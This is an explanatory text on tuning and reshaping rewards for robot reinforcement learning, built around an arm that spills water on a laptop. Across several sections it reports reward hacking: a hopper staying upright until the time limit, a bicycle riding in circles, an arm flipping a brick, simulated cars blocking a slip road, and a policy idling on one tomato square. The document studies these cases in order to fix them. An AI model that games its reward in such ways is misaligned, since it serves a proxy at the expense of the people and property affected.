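$$R_{\text{short}} = 10 - 1.0 - 0.05 \times 20\,\gamma^{30}, \qquad R_{\text{long}} = 10 - 1.6 - 0.001 \times 20\,\gamma^{30}$$

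| Discount factor γ | What the penalty of 20 counts as | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.00 | 8.38 |
| 0.99 | 14.8 | 8.26 | 8.39 |
| 0.98 | 10.9 | 8.45 | 8.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 8.96 | 8.40 |

A perfect learner takes the long route at a discount factor of 0.99 and the short one at 0.9. The two routes tie at about 0.984, so lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 is enough to make the robot carry the cup past the laptop. At 0.9, the engineers would have to raise the penalty to about 290 before the long route had the higher return.

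A discount factor close to 1 makes it harder to tell which action helped, because returns then include more chance events from later in the run. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, found that one method was extremely sensitive to a discount. The method gives the robot a budget of permitted harm and has a separate discount for that budget. With this discount at 0.95, the method failed to keep the robot within the limit, and harm scores reached 84 to 102. At 0.999, the robot stayed within the limit but earned a reward near zero or below.

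The length of a training run matters for the same reason as the discount factor. If the engineers cut off every run after 30 steps, no run includes the penalty for a spill, and the returns go back to 9.0 and 8.4. A time limit can also cause problems when the robot is rewarded for staying upright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward but earned a bonus for every step it stayed upright. One algorithm learned only to keep the robot upright until the 1,000-step limit.

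Many algorithms also give an entropy bonus, which rewards random actions so that the policy keeps trying new things. Some of them count this bonus as part of the return. If it is worth 0.12 a step in the cup example, it outweighs the movement penalty of 0.1, and every extra step adds 0.02 to the return. Without any penalty for spills, the long route then has a higher return than the short one, 10.32 compared with 10.20, but an arm that takes 200 steps to deliver the cup gets 14. Engineers often shrink the bonus as training goes on, which removes this incentive to take extra steps.

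### Settings that limit how the robot can move

An action bound keeps every command from the network within a permitted range. It applies in all states, including those not encountered in training, so it is more dependable than a reward. For example, limiting how fast the wrist can turn rules out the quickest ways of tipping a cup.

Such limits can have side effects on what the policy learns. Suppose the engineers halve the arm's top speed, so that the short route takes 20 steps and the long one 32. With an immediate penalty of 20 for each spill, the long route had the higher return at full speed, 8.38 compared with 8.0. At half speed the short route has the higher return, 7.0 compared with 6.78, because the extra distance now takes twice as many steps. If the slower arm also spills less often on the short route, that route's return rises further. The resulting policy may still be safe enough,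 but the engineers would have to measure the new rate of spills to know. A speed limit also slows down useful movements, such as righting a cup that has begun to tip.

The control rate is the number of commands the robot receives each second. A higher rate lets the policy correct an error sooner, but it also discounts future rewards more heavily per second, because the discount factor applies at each step. At ten commands a second, the 30-step delay lasts three seconds. At fifty, three seconds is 150 steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the penalty of 20 to 4.4. Even if the engineers rescale the movement penalty so that each route incurs the same movement penalty as before, the short route now returns 8.78 and the long one 8.40. To restore the old balance, they would need to raise the discount factor to about 0.998.

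### Settings that affect only the search

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the network's internal numbers. If it is too high, an update can overshoot a good policy, and if it is too low, training may end before the policy is any good. The batch size is the amount of experience that goes into each update. When the chance of a spill is 5%, a batch of 20 deliveries by the short route contains no spill 36% of the time, and the policy is then updated as if the route were harmless. With 200 deliveries, this almost never happens. The number of updates determines how long training lasts.

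Adjusting hyperparameters can help a policy that is stuck on the short route even though the long one has the higher return, as can happen with the immediate spill penalty of 20. Larger updates, or more random movement during training, may make it switch to the long route.

Settings can have large effects on return, and they interact. Henderson and colleagues trained the hopping robot with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A network with two layers of 64 units earned an average return of 2,790. One with layers of 400 and 300 units earned 61, with the other settings at their defaults. By a standard measure, each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much as the smaller network's, so it probably needed smaller updates.

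*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) tested up to eleven settings per algorithm. The worst value of a setting came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases, and the setting that mattered most varied by task. But performance averaged over several runs changed fairly smoothly with the settings, which makes automatic search practical. On two simple tasks, search programs limited to the equivalent of ten full training runs usually found settings that performed about as well as the best from a manual sweep of 125 runs.

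All of these gains are measured in return. If the reward leaves out spills, as the original one did, even the best search settings will only make the arm learn the short route more reliably.

### The seed

The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting numbers and the order in which it sees the data. Changing the seed redraws these choices but leaves the objective and the search method the same. In *GzDRL* (2026), a training system for simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed had identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely.

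Results can vary enough between seeds to mislead researchers. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that, by a statistical test, they appeared to come from different methods. Eimer and colleagues found that tuned settings can perform much worse on new seeds. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, settings that scored 71 on the seed used for tuning scored 341 on new seeds (lower is better). They recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing.

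The random seed can also change how a robot does a task. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained arms to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the arm learned to turn the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but was likely to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added noise to their actions and kept the one that still succeeded most often. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of imitation learning on a low-cost arm, the seed affected whether the arm started moving at all under one pretrained model, SmolVLA.

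Other recent results show much less variation. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained imitation policies on twelve simulated tasks with three seeds each, and their average success rates had standard deviations of only 0.18 to 1.74 percentage points. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which trained policies on recorded data, also found little variation between seeds. However, both measured success, and an arm that drops and catches its peg can succeed as often as one that turns it carefully, so stable success rates are only weak evidence that policies trained with different seeds behave alike.

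*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method meant to make separate training runs behave alike. The method raises the bonus for random actions where the runs' estimates of an action's value differ, which pulls their policies towards a common default. This would make the results of retraining easier to predict, but it would not make the policies safe, since all of them could take the same short route past the laptop.

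Training ten policies and keeping the safest is legitimate, because a policy that behaves safely does so however it was chosen. But engineers can mistake a lucky test result for safe behaviour. Suppose all ten policies take the short route, and each is tested on 20 deliveries. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them finishes without a spill. The chosen policy therefore needs a fresh test, and after any retraining the engineers can't rely on their earlier luck.

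### Jerky motion

Learned policies often make robots shake or twitch. Most reinforcement learning algorithms add randomness to the actions during training, but the finished robot normally takes the most likely action, so engineers improve one version of the policy and then use another. The reward may also not penalize shaking. *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gillen, Ozmen and Byl, 2021) describes a simulated arm that reaches its target and then trembles there without losing reward, because its hand stays inside the target region.

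A common treatment is to subtract a smoothness term from the reward at each step:

$$r_t^{\text{smooth}} = r_t - w\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

Here a_t is the current action, a_{t−1} is the previous one and w is a weight that the engineers choose. Squaring the change penalises a sudden movement more than a gradual one over the same distance. If an action is a target angle for a joint, changing it by 0.5 radians in one step gives a penalty of 0.25w. Making the same change in ten equal steps gives a total penalty of 10 × 0.05² × w = 0.025w, a tenth as much. If w is too high, the arm moves so gradually that it cannot pull back from a hand or steady a tipping cup in time.

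Gillen and colleagues tried a different treatment, direct random search. It starts from a trained policy with internal numbers θ and draws 64 small random changes, δ₁ to δ₆₄. For each change, the robot does one run with δ added to θ and one with δ subtracted, always taking the most likely action. The search then moves θ towards the changes that helped:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\,\sigma_R} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(R_i^{+} - R_i^{-}\right)\delta_i$$

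R⁺ and R⁻ are the returns of the two runs, n is 64, σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns, and α sets the size of the update. With 200 updates, the method takes 25,600 runs, which the researchers estimate would take about 14 hours on a real arm.

On a simulated two-legged walker, the worst of six policies fell in 42.67% of 300 test runs before the search and in 4% afterwards. Four others also fell less often after the search, while the sixth, which had not fallen before, fell once.

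On the arm, the same search did not significantly improve the results. The shaking stopped only after Gillen and colleagues also changed the objective. They scaled the return using an estimate of how many dimensions the robot's motion occupies, which is low when the joints move in a coordinated way. In the reaching runs they show, the smooth policy earned exactly the same reward as the shaky one. The new objective reduced performance on some other tasks, and the average return for picking up and placing a block fell from −6 to −11.

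The difference between the two robots fits the distinction between improving a search and changing its objective. A fall lowers the walker's reward by ending its run early, so a better search can reduce falls. Shaking inside the target region does not lower the reward, so the search could not select against it until the objective took account of it.

### An AI agent that adjusts the settings

Engineers can also delegate the adjustments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, describe a system called Kuafu, in which an AI agent running on GPT-5.5 reads the results of training and chooses the next settings. The agent first writes the task as a series of stages with conditions that a program can check. A planner carries out the task in simulation, and a network learns to copy the planner by imitation. The system then freezes this network, and reinforcement learning trains a second one to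 correct it:

$$a = \text{clip}(b + \alpha c), \qquad |c_i| \le \rho_{\max} \text{ for every part } i$$

In this formula, b is the command from the frozen network, c is the correction and a is the command the robot receives. Both networks take the observation and the current stage as input. The clip function keeps the command within the robot's limits. The two main settings are α, which scales the correction, and ρ_max, which caps each component of it. With α = 0.5 and ρ_max = 0.1, the correction can change any component of the command by at most 0.05.

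The agent's written instructions include rules for responding to a collapse, defined as a fall in the success rate to half of its earlier peak or lower. After a collapse, the agent phases in the correction more slowly, over as many as 1,000 rounds of training. If the collapse came near or after the end of the phase-in, the agent also lowers the final α or tightens the caps on the parts of the action most likely to be at fault.

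If success is low and the reward is flat, the agent may allow larger corrections. If the reward improves while success drops sharply, the agent treats the reward as misleading and limits the correction. The final α must stay between 0.05 and 1.5, and a single revision can normally change a setting by at most half its current value.

The finished controllers succeeded in 82.03% of runs on average across nine simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and opening drawers. The frozen network alone succeeded in 24.75%, and a version whose correction learned from sparse rewards succeeded in 35.67%. The planner they had all learned from, directly or indirectly, succeeded in 83.76%. Developing the controllers took about 123 hours on one graphics processor, including failed attempts. Eureka, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the reward, took about 480 hours and had an average success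 rate of 12.85%.

The controllers also moved more smoothly than people steering the simulated arm by remote control, scoring −3.14 compared with −4.44 on a scale where numbers closer to zero mean smoother motion.

These results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how much the agent's choice of settings contributed. The weaker versions also lacked the staged reward or the correction, and none of the main comparisons changed only the settings, from chosen to fixed. Wang and colleagues did vary the imitation network's settings alone, on two of the tasks. Success at stacking three cubes ranged from 0.1% to 30%, depending on the network's size and which future actions it learned to predict. Spacing those actions further apart usually helped with stacking but lowered success in every matched test of hanging up a cup, so settings that suit one task may not suit another.

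The system was also built to raise success rates, and neither the agent's instructions nor the main results cover damage done along the way. If the frozen network carries the cup past the laptop, a tight cap on the correction will keep the cup close to that path, because a correction of at most 5 cm cannot produce a 20 cm detour. Engineers could make such a system safer by adding spills to the measurements the agent reads and giving it a rule for responding to them.

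### Tuning from recorded data

Testing bad hyperparameters on a real robot can cause damage. In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) avoid this by building a rough simulator from recordings. When the policy takes an action, the simulator finds the three most similar recorded moments and returns the outcome of one of them, usually a close match. The researchers train a policy from start to finish in this simulator with each candidate setting, then use the best setting on the real system. If the policy tries something unlike anything in the recordings, the run ends with the lowest recorded return, to keep training close to recorded situations.

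On two small simulated control problems, the method chose settings about as good as a full search in the true environment would have found. Even 500 recorded steps were enough. These were easy problems, and the theory offers little reassurance about harder ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated total reward is at most

$$\varepsilon_r T + \frac{\varepsilon_p\, r_{\max} T^2}{2}$$

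where ε_r and ε_p are the simulator's errors in predicting rewards and next states, r_max is the largest possible reward per step and T is the number of steps in the whole course of training. With T = 15,000, r_max = 1 and ε_p = 0.001, the second term alone is 112,500. The total reward cannot exceed 15,000, so the bound says nothing in this case.

The method failed on a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A good controller rarely drops the pole, so recordings of it contained almost no falls. In the simulator built from those recordings, the pole never fell, so nearly every setting looked excellent. Recordings of random movements contained plenty of falls but no long stretches of balancing, and they also led to poor choices of settings.

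The same thing could happen with the cup. Suppose the engineers record 200 careful deliveries by the long route without a spill. The lowest return in the recordings is then 8.4, the same as for a perfect delivery. In the simulator, a policy that strays towards the laptop would score about as well as one that keeps away. Recordings of near misses, or of deliberate spills on a dummy laptop, would be more useful for tuning than another hundred clean runs.

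### The cost of a search and the choice of a winner

Each combination of settings that engineers try can require a full training run. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that real robots learned simple skills, such as opening a door, in two to four hours of practice. At two hours per run, testing every combination of three values for seven settings would take 2,187 runs, or about six months of continuous training. The same search may take little time in simulation, but the best settings then have to work on the real robot too.

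A hyperparameter search usually picks the policy with the highest return. For the cup task under the original reward, that policy soaks the laptop in one delivery out of twenty. Even bizarre behaviour can score well. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimming robot that curls up and flails instead of swimming, yet earns a return of about 130, higher than the averages of three of the four algorithms they tested on that task. They recommend watching videos of the policy as well as checking its return.

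The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to consider violations as well as reward when they select a model, because a system with slightly less reward and far fewer violations may be better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) used a stricter rule for one of the methods it compared, choosing the settings with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. Because the settings had to solve the task, the rule could not select an arm that stands still.

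Counting violations makes the search slower. Showing that a policy's spill rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a spill, so testing sixteen candidate settings takes nearly 48,000 runs, or 96 days at 500 runs a day. Engineers can avoid most of these runs by discarding obviously bad candidates after a short test. Small differences in success rate are also weak evidence that one setting is better than another. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated 50 imitation policies three times each on the same 1,150 episodes, and the success rate of a typical policy still varied by 1.4 percentage points.

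A search that counts spills may find a policy that takes the long route even though the reward favours the short one. This can happen when training stops before finding the short route. Such a policy is reasonable to use as long as nobody trains it further on the same reward, which would probably lead it to the short route.

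## Changing the reward

A policy is more likely to stay safe under further training if the reward favours safe behaviour. Engineers can add a penalty for harm, which changes which behaviour has the highest return. They can also add a hint, which is an extra reward for progress, such as bringing a cup closer to its destination. A hint should help training find the best behaviour sooner without changing what that behaviour is. Finally, engineers can ask people to judge what the robot does, then use their answers to infer a new reward or a correction to the old one.

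Papers often use the term "reward shaping" for both penalties and hints, but a penalty can remove a harm that the original reward doesn't account for, while a properly designed hint cannot. If the penalty is too large, though, the robot can learn to do nothing.

### How large a penalty should be

Suppose the engineers subtract w from the return for each spill on the laptop. This number is the penalty weight. The expected returns in the cup example are then

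$$R_{\text{short}} = 9.0 - 0.05w, \qquad R_{\text{long}} = 8.4 - 0.001w, \qquad R_{\text{still}} = 0$$

The long route earns more reward than the short one when 0.049w is greater than 0.6, so when w is above about 12.2. Standing still earns more than the long route when 0.001w is greater than 8.4, so when w is above 8,400. At any weight between the two, a perfect learner takes the long route, as the designers want.

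Although the range is wide, the exact choice of w matters because a policy starts training with little skill. Suppose that early in training the policy takes the long route and spills water on the laptop half the time. Its average return is 8.4 − 0.5w, which is negative when w exceeds 16.8. Above that weight, the policy gets a higher return by standing still.

| Penalty weight w | Short route | Long route | Clumsy beginner on the long route | Standing still |
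|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.40 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.39 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 15 | 8.25 | 8.385 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 8.38 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 200 | −1.0 | 8.20 | −91.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −491 | −1.60 | −4,991.6 | 0 |

The penalty of 20 from the earlier examples is therefore right for a skilled policy but can stop a beginner from learning. On the long route, carrying the cup is worthwhile only if the chance of a spill is below 8.4/w, where w is the weight of the penalty. This threshold is 42% at a weight of 20 and 0.84% at a weight of 1,000. A beginner can reach such a low spill rate only through practice, which the penalty discourages.

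Another option is to set the weight w to the true cost of the damage. This is a good guide to what the finished policy should do, but a poor choice for the start of training. If a soaked laptop costs 1,000 euros and a delivery is worth 2 euros, then one unit of reward is worth 0.20 euros and w is 5,000. The long route still has a positive return of 3.4, so a skilled arm should carry the cup. But for a beginner, carrying the cup beats standing still only if it spills in fewer than 0.17% of runs. If a delivery is worth only 1 euro, w is 10,000 and even a skilled arm should stand still, which is sensible because the expected damage on the long route is also 1 euro per delivery.

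A low weight can instead leave a policy stuck on the short route. The slight detour described earlier, with 12 steps and a 4.5% chance of a spill, returns 8.8 − 0.045w and beats the short route only when w exceeds 40.

No constant weight satisfies both conditions, since it must be below 16.8 for the beginner and above 40 for the policy on the short route. Engineers can instead change the weight during training, for example by using 15 until the arm delivers the cup reliably and then raising it to 50. At 50, the short route returns 6.5, the slight detour 6.55 and the long route 8.35, so even a small move away from the laptop increases the return. Constrained methods, which the next section covers, adjust the weight automatically.

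The engineers could instead penalise closeness to the laptop. Suppose eight steps of the short route pass within 30 cm of it and none of the long route's do. A penalty of 0.1 for each such step lowers the short route's return to 8.2, below the long route's 8.4. Every run on the short route receives this penalty, but only one in twenty has a spill, so the policy needs far fewer runs to learn from the penalty than from spills. The beginner's return on the long route stays at 8.4, so the beginner gains nothing by stopping. But without a penalty for spilling, holding the cup steady would not increase its return either, so the engineers would probably need both penalties.

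Each penalty covers only the laptop. If a phone lies beside the long route, the policy's return does not change when the phone gets wet. Engineers can extend the penalty to any damage a simulator can measure, as in the household tasks compared later, but they still have to decide what counts as damage.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Hints are useful when the main reward is rare. An arm that earns 10 for delivering a cup and nothing before that may try thousands of random movements before it earns anything. The obvious hint is a small reward for each step that brings the cup closer to its destination, but this can train the arm to behave in undesired ways.

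Suppose the hint is 0.5 for each step towards the destination and 0 for each step back. The arm can then move the cup back and forth until the run ends. Each pair of steps gains 0.5 and loses 0.2 in movement penalties, for a net reward of 0.3. Over 200 steps the arm collects 30, more than it could earn by delivering the cup promptly. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known case in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away.

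The slides explain a paper with the same title. In it, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints without changing the best policy. The engineers first choose a potential, written Φ, which gives a number to every state. It might be higher the closer the cup is to its destination. The hint for moving from state x_t to state x_{t+1} is then

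$$F(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the arm earns exactly as much for a step forwards as it loses for the same step back, so moving the cup to and fro earns nothing.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted hints over a run of T steps. Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels out:

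$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(x_{T+1}) - \Phi(x_1)$$

If the potential is set to zero whenever a run ends, the hints add only −Φ(x₁) to the return. This amount depends only on where the run started, so it is the same for every policy from a given start, and the policy that was best before is still the best.

In the cup example, let the potential be −2 at the start and rise to 0 at the destination. The hints then add 2 to every return. The short route now returns 11.0, the long route 10.4 and standing still 2.0, so the short route is still ahead by 0.6.

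This is also why such hints cannot remove a harm that the reward leaves out. An engineer might give the space near the laptop a potential of −5, hoping to keep the arm out. The arm loses 5 when it enters that space and gets the 5 back when it leaves, so passing the laptop does not lower its total reward for the run.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy the best one unless the engineers know more about the environment. A penalty for spills is deliberately of this other kind, since it is meant to make the long route best where it was not before.

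A good potential can greatly speed up learning. Suppose Φ gives, for each state, the highest return the robot can still earn from there. The ordinary reward plus the hint is then zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so the robot can tell good actions from bad ones by looking a single step ahead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes earlier work that used this property to train directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. The main example was a pole balancing on a cart, with a potential from simulation. When the potential was too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor.

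The proof concerns the best policy, but real training often stops at another one, and hints can affect where it stops. With the potential of −5 near the laptop, a robot early in training might avoid that space, discover the long route and keep using it. But that would be luck, since the short route would still have the higher return. Hints are more useful alongside a penalty for spills, because they can then help training find a route that really is the best.

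### The arm that flipped the brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe an early example of hints that went wrong. They wanted a simulated robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each run lasted 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded the arm only for stacked bricks, it learned nothing, because random movements were very unlikely to stack them even once.

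Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded intermediate stages too. The arm earned 0.125 when its fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table and 1 when the bricks were stacked. With these rewards the arm learned to grasp the brick but not to stack it. It learned the whole task after the researchers added rewards that grew smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

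Several earlier versions of the reward had failed in ways nobody expected. In one, the arm flipped the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. If that point is on the underside, flipping the brick raises the point without lifting the brick. In another, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In a third, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

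A reward can be highest for the intended behaviour and still be hard to learn from, as in the last failure. Stacking earned more than holding, but to stack, the arm had to let go and briefly earn less. Adding a potential would not necessarily have solved this, because a poorly chosen one can create the same temporary drop in reward.

Popov and colleagues found that changing where runs began could replace some of the hints. They started training runs at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some began with the brick almost in place. The simple reward for stacked bricks was then enough. Every seed learned the task within a million steps, which they estimated at less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. They tested the policies from the ordinary starting positions. The same approach could help the clumsy beginner, who would practise the last few steps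 of the long route before attempting all sixteen.

The experiment is old, and its measure of success, stacking, did not account for damage. It is still a useful warning about rewarding a proxy for the intended result, such as using the height of one point to represent a successful grasp.

### Rewards fitted to one training set-up

Most engineers design rewards by trial and error. They try a reward, watch what the trained policy does, adjust the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. One danger is that the final reward works only with the algorithm and settings used to design it.

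Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. A reward is overfit if it does better than some alternative in the set-up where the engineers tested it, but worse across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. They measure performance on the true task, separately from the reward.

Their test task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature has 200 steps and must be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers compared 5,196 such rewards under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. A reward's rank in one set-up was a poor predictor of its rank in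 another.

They also asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings for the task. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted, even on such a simple grid.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to experts' tendency to rate how good each situation is, even though the algorithm adds up the ratings over the whole run. An engineer might make the same mistake with the cup by reasoning that an upright cup is good and rewarding it with 0.2 per step, in runs that last up to 200 steps. The perfect learner then holds the cup still for 190 steps and delivers it by the short route at the last moment, for a return of 49.0. Delivering it promptly by the same route returns 11.0.

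In a fixed environment, overfitting does little harm if the engineers have tested the policy properly and leave it alone, even if the reward would have failed with another algorithm. It becomes a problem when they retrain the policy with new settings and assume that the old reward will produce the same behaviour. In the example with the delayed moisture sensor, a slightly lower discount factor was enough to make the robot move the cup past the laptop again.

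The experts' percentages also come from one artificial task, so we can't use them to estimate how many robot rewards are wrong. But a robot's reward usually has more than four numbers that could be set incorrectly.

### Penalising what people flag

To penalise a harm, engineers normally have to describe it precisely enough for a program to detect. That is easy for water on a laptop but hard for a movement that merely looks reckless. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, let people label examples instead. Their method has four steps:

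1. Record what a trained policy does, and have an expert label each pair of a state and an action as desirable or undesirable.
2. Fit a decision tree to the labels. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and the action, and it can judge pairs that the expert never saw.
3. Read the tree to see what the bad actions have in common, and correct it if necessary.
4. Train the policy again, and reduce the reward whenever the tree flags an action.

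To reduce the reward for a flagged action, the program multiplies it by a factor α between 0 and 1 if it is positive, and divides it by α if it is negative. Suppose that each step past the laptop earns −0.1, as in the cup example, and that α is 0.1. A flagged step then earns −1.0, so flagging a single step of the short route lowers the route's return from 9.0 to 8.1, below the long route's 8.4. The method would fail if ordinary steps earned 0, because multiplying or dividing 0 by α still gives 0. The engineers would then have to subtract a fixed amount instead.

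Carmel and Katz tested the method on three systems, none of which was a robot. The first controlled how fast a computer sends data over a network, and sometimes reduced the speed when the network was almost idle. The second controlled traffic lights, and sometimes gave a green light to empty lanes while others were jammed. The third played Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats apples, and sometimes turned away from an apple for no apparent reason.

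| System | Fall in undesirable behaviour | Effect on reward | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network control | about 60% | generally higher | up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | about 89.4% | higher | about 11% per run, plus 30–40 more rounds |
| Snake | about 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% |

These reductions are large, but they are limited evidence about the cup. With the traffic lights, the bad actions also made traffic worse, so removing them raised the reward. The same was probably true of the network, where slowing down wastes capacity. The original training had apparently failed to find better behaviour. The arm's shortcut past the laptop, however, gets more reward than the safe route. Only Snake showed a loss of reward, and it was small, so there is little evidence about harms that the original reward strongly favours.

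The other limitation is that the researchers labelled actions by criteria they had already worked out, whereas the method's appeal is that an expert can recognise a bad action without being able to define it. For the network, they looked for moments when the ratio of sent to received data had stayed below 1.2. The tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, so it largely rediscovered their rule. They used about 22,000 labelled pairs for the network and about 96,000 for the traffic lights, far more than a person could comfortably label one at a time.

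Carmel and Katz suggest that engineers could replace the factor with a potential-based term like those Ng and colleagues devised. This might help where the original training only failed to find a better policy. It would not help with the laptop, because the short route would still be the best one with such a term.

Labels for single actions also miss harms that build up over several steps. When a robot delivers water jerkily, each step may look safe on its own, but together the steps make the water slosh. The researchers plan to extend the method to whole runs.

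### Repairing a reward with people's comparisons

People can compare whole runs more easily than they can label thousands of actions. A common approach shows them pairs of runs, asks which they prefer and learns a reward from the answers. Starting from nothing takes many comparisons, however, and wastes whatever the engineers already got right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the engineers' reward and learn a correction to it:

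$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + g$$

Here g is a neural network that gives a correction for each step. The method also needs a reference policy, which supplies runs for comparison and need not be very good. Each cycle begins by training a policy on the current reward and recording runs from that policy and from the reference policy. People then choose which run in each pair they prefer. The method fits g to all the answers so far and repeats the cycle with the corrected reward.

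To fit g, the method assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher return, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. The probability that they prefer run A to run B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the returns under the corrected reward. Under the original reward, the long route returns 8.4 and the short one 9.0, so the formula gives a 35% chance that people prefer the long route. If they nearly always prefer it, g has to change. A correction of −2 for the short route lowers its return to 7.0 and raises the probability to 80%.

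Raising the return of the long route by 2 would fit the answers just as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discourage this with two extra terms, which fade as the repair progresses. The first term keeps g close to zero for both runs when the old reward agreed with people. The second applies when the old reward disagreed, and keeps g close to zero for the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other one. Without these terms, training tended to overvalue whatever the reference policy did.

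The method was tested on four simulated tasks: choosing lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, merging self-driving cars into traffic, and watering tomatoes on a small grid. In each, the original reward led to bad behaviour. The cars, for example, earned reward for the average speed of traffic and learned to block the slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. The repaired rewards led to policies that matched or beat those from every other method tested, usually after fewer comparisons.

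One of the other methods, which learned the reward from scratch, failed on the tomato task. People preferred runs that visited more tomatoes, so the method learned to reward standing on a tomato square. The resulting policy stayed on one square and left the other tomatoes dry.

Training for too long on a repaired reward can undo the benefit of the repair, as happened in the insulin task. The original reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, and the repaired one led to near-optimal treatment. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, the patient's results eventually got worse. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks. A likely explanation is that people had compared only runs from policies with a certain amount of training. Longer training led the insulin policy to behaviour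 that nobody had judged, where the correction to the reward was little more than a guess. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. Engineers who want to train for longer could collect new comparisons as they go.

The method guarantees only that a policy that has stopped changing between rounds is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that people never make mistakes and that they compare every possible pair of runs. If the reference policy itself takes the short route, the guarantee does not protect the laptop.

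In the experiments, a program rather than a person chose the preferred run. It used the true reward, with some random errors. Results on the tomato task got worse when the researchers doubled the noise, which would, for example, reduce the program's accuracy on a given comparison from 90% to 75%.

Real people might also judge the cup deliveries by how they ended. Someone who sees a dry short run next to a dry long one may reasonably prefer the quicker one. In the traffic and tomato tasks, each round compared 19 runs from one policy with 19 from the other. Even 19 cup deliveries by the short route could easily all stay dry, so people comparing them would need to know that the close pass is risky, or see many more runs.

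None of the four tasks involved a robot arm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work from the same year by Cao and others, who also added a learned correction to an existing reward and improved results on robot manipulation. That simpler method did poorly on most of the four tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it worked on the robots because the original rewards already led to useful progress.

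### The reward as evidence of what the designers meant

All of these methods produce a new reward, which the robot then maximises as if it were exactly right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should instead treat its reward as evidence of what the designers wanted. The designers wrote the reward with certain surroundings in mind, so it gives little evidence of how they would value anything those surroundings did not contain.

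One example is a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. Its designer rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass, but doesn't consider lava because there is none where the robot trains. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the missing penalty doesn't show that the designer doesn't mind lava. If the robot encounters lava later, the cautious choice is to go round it.

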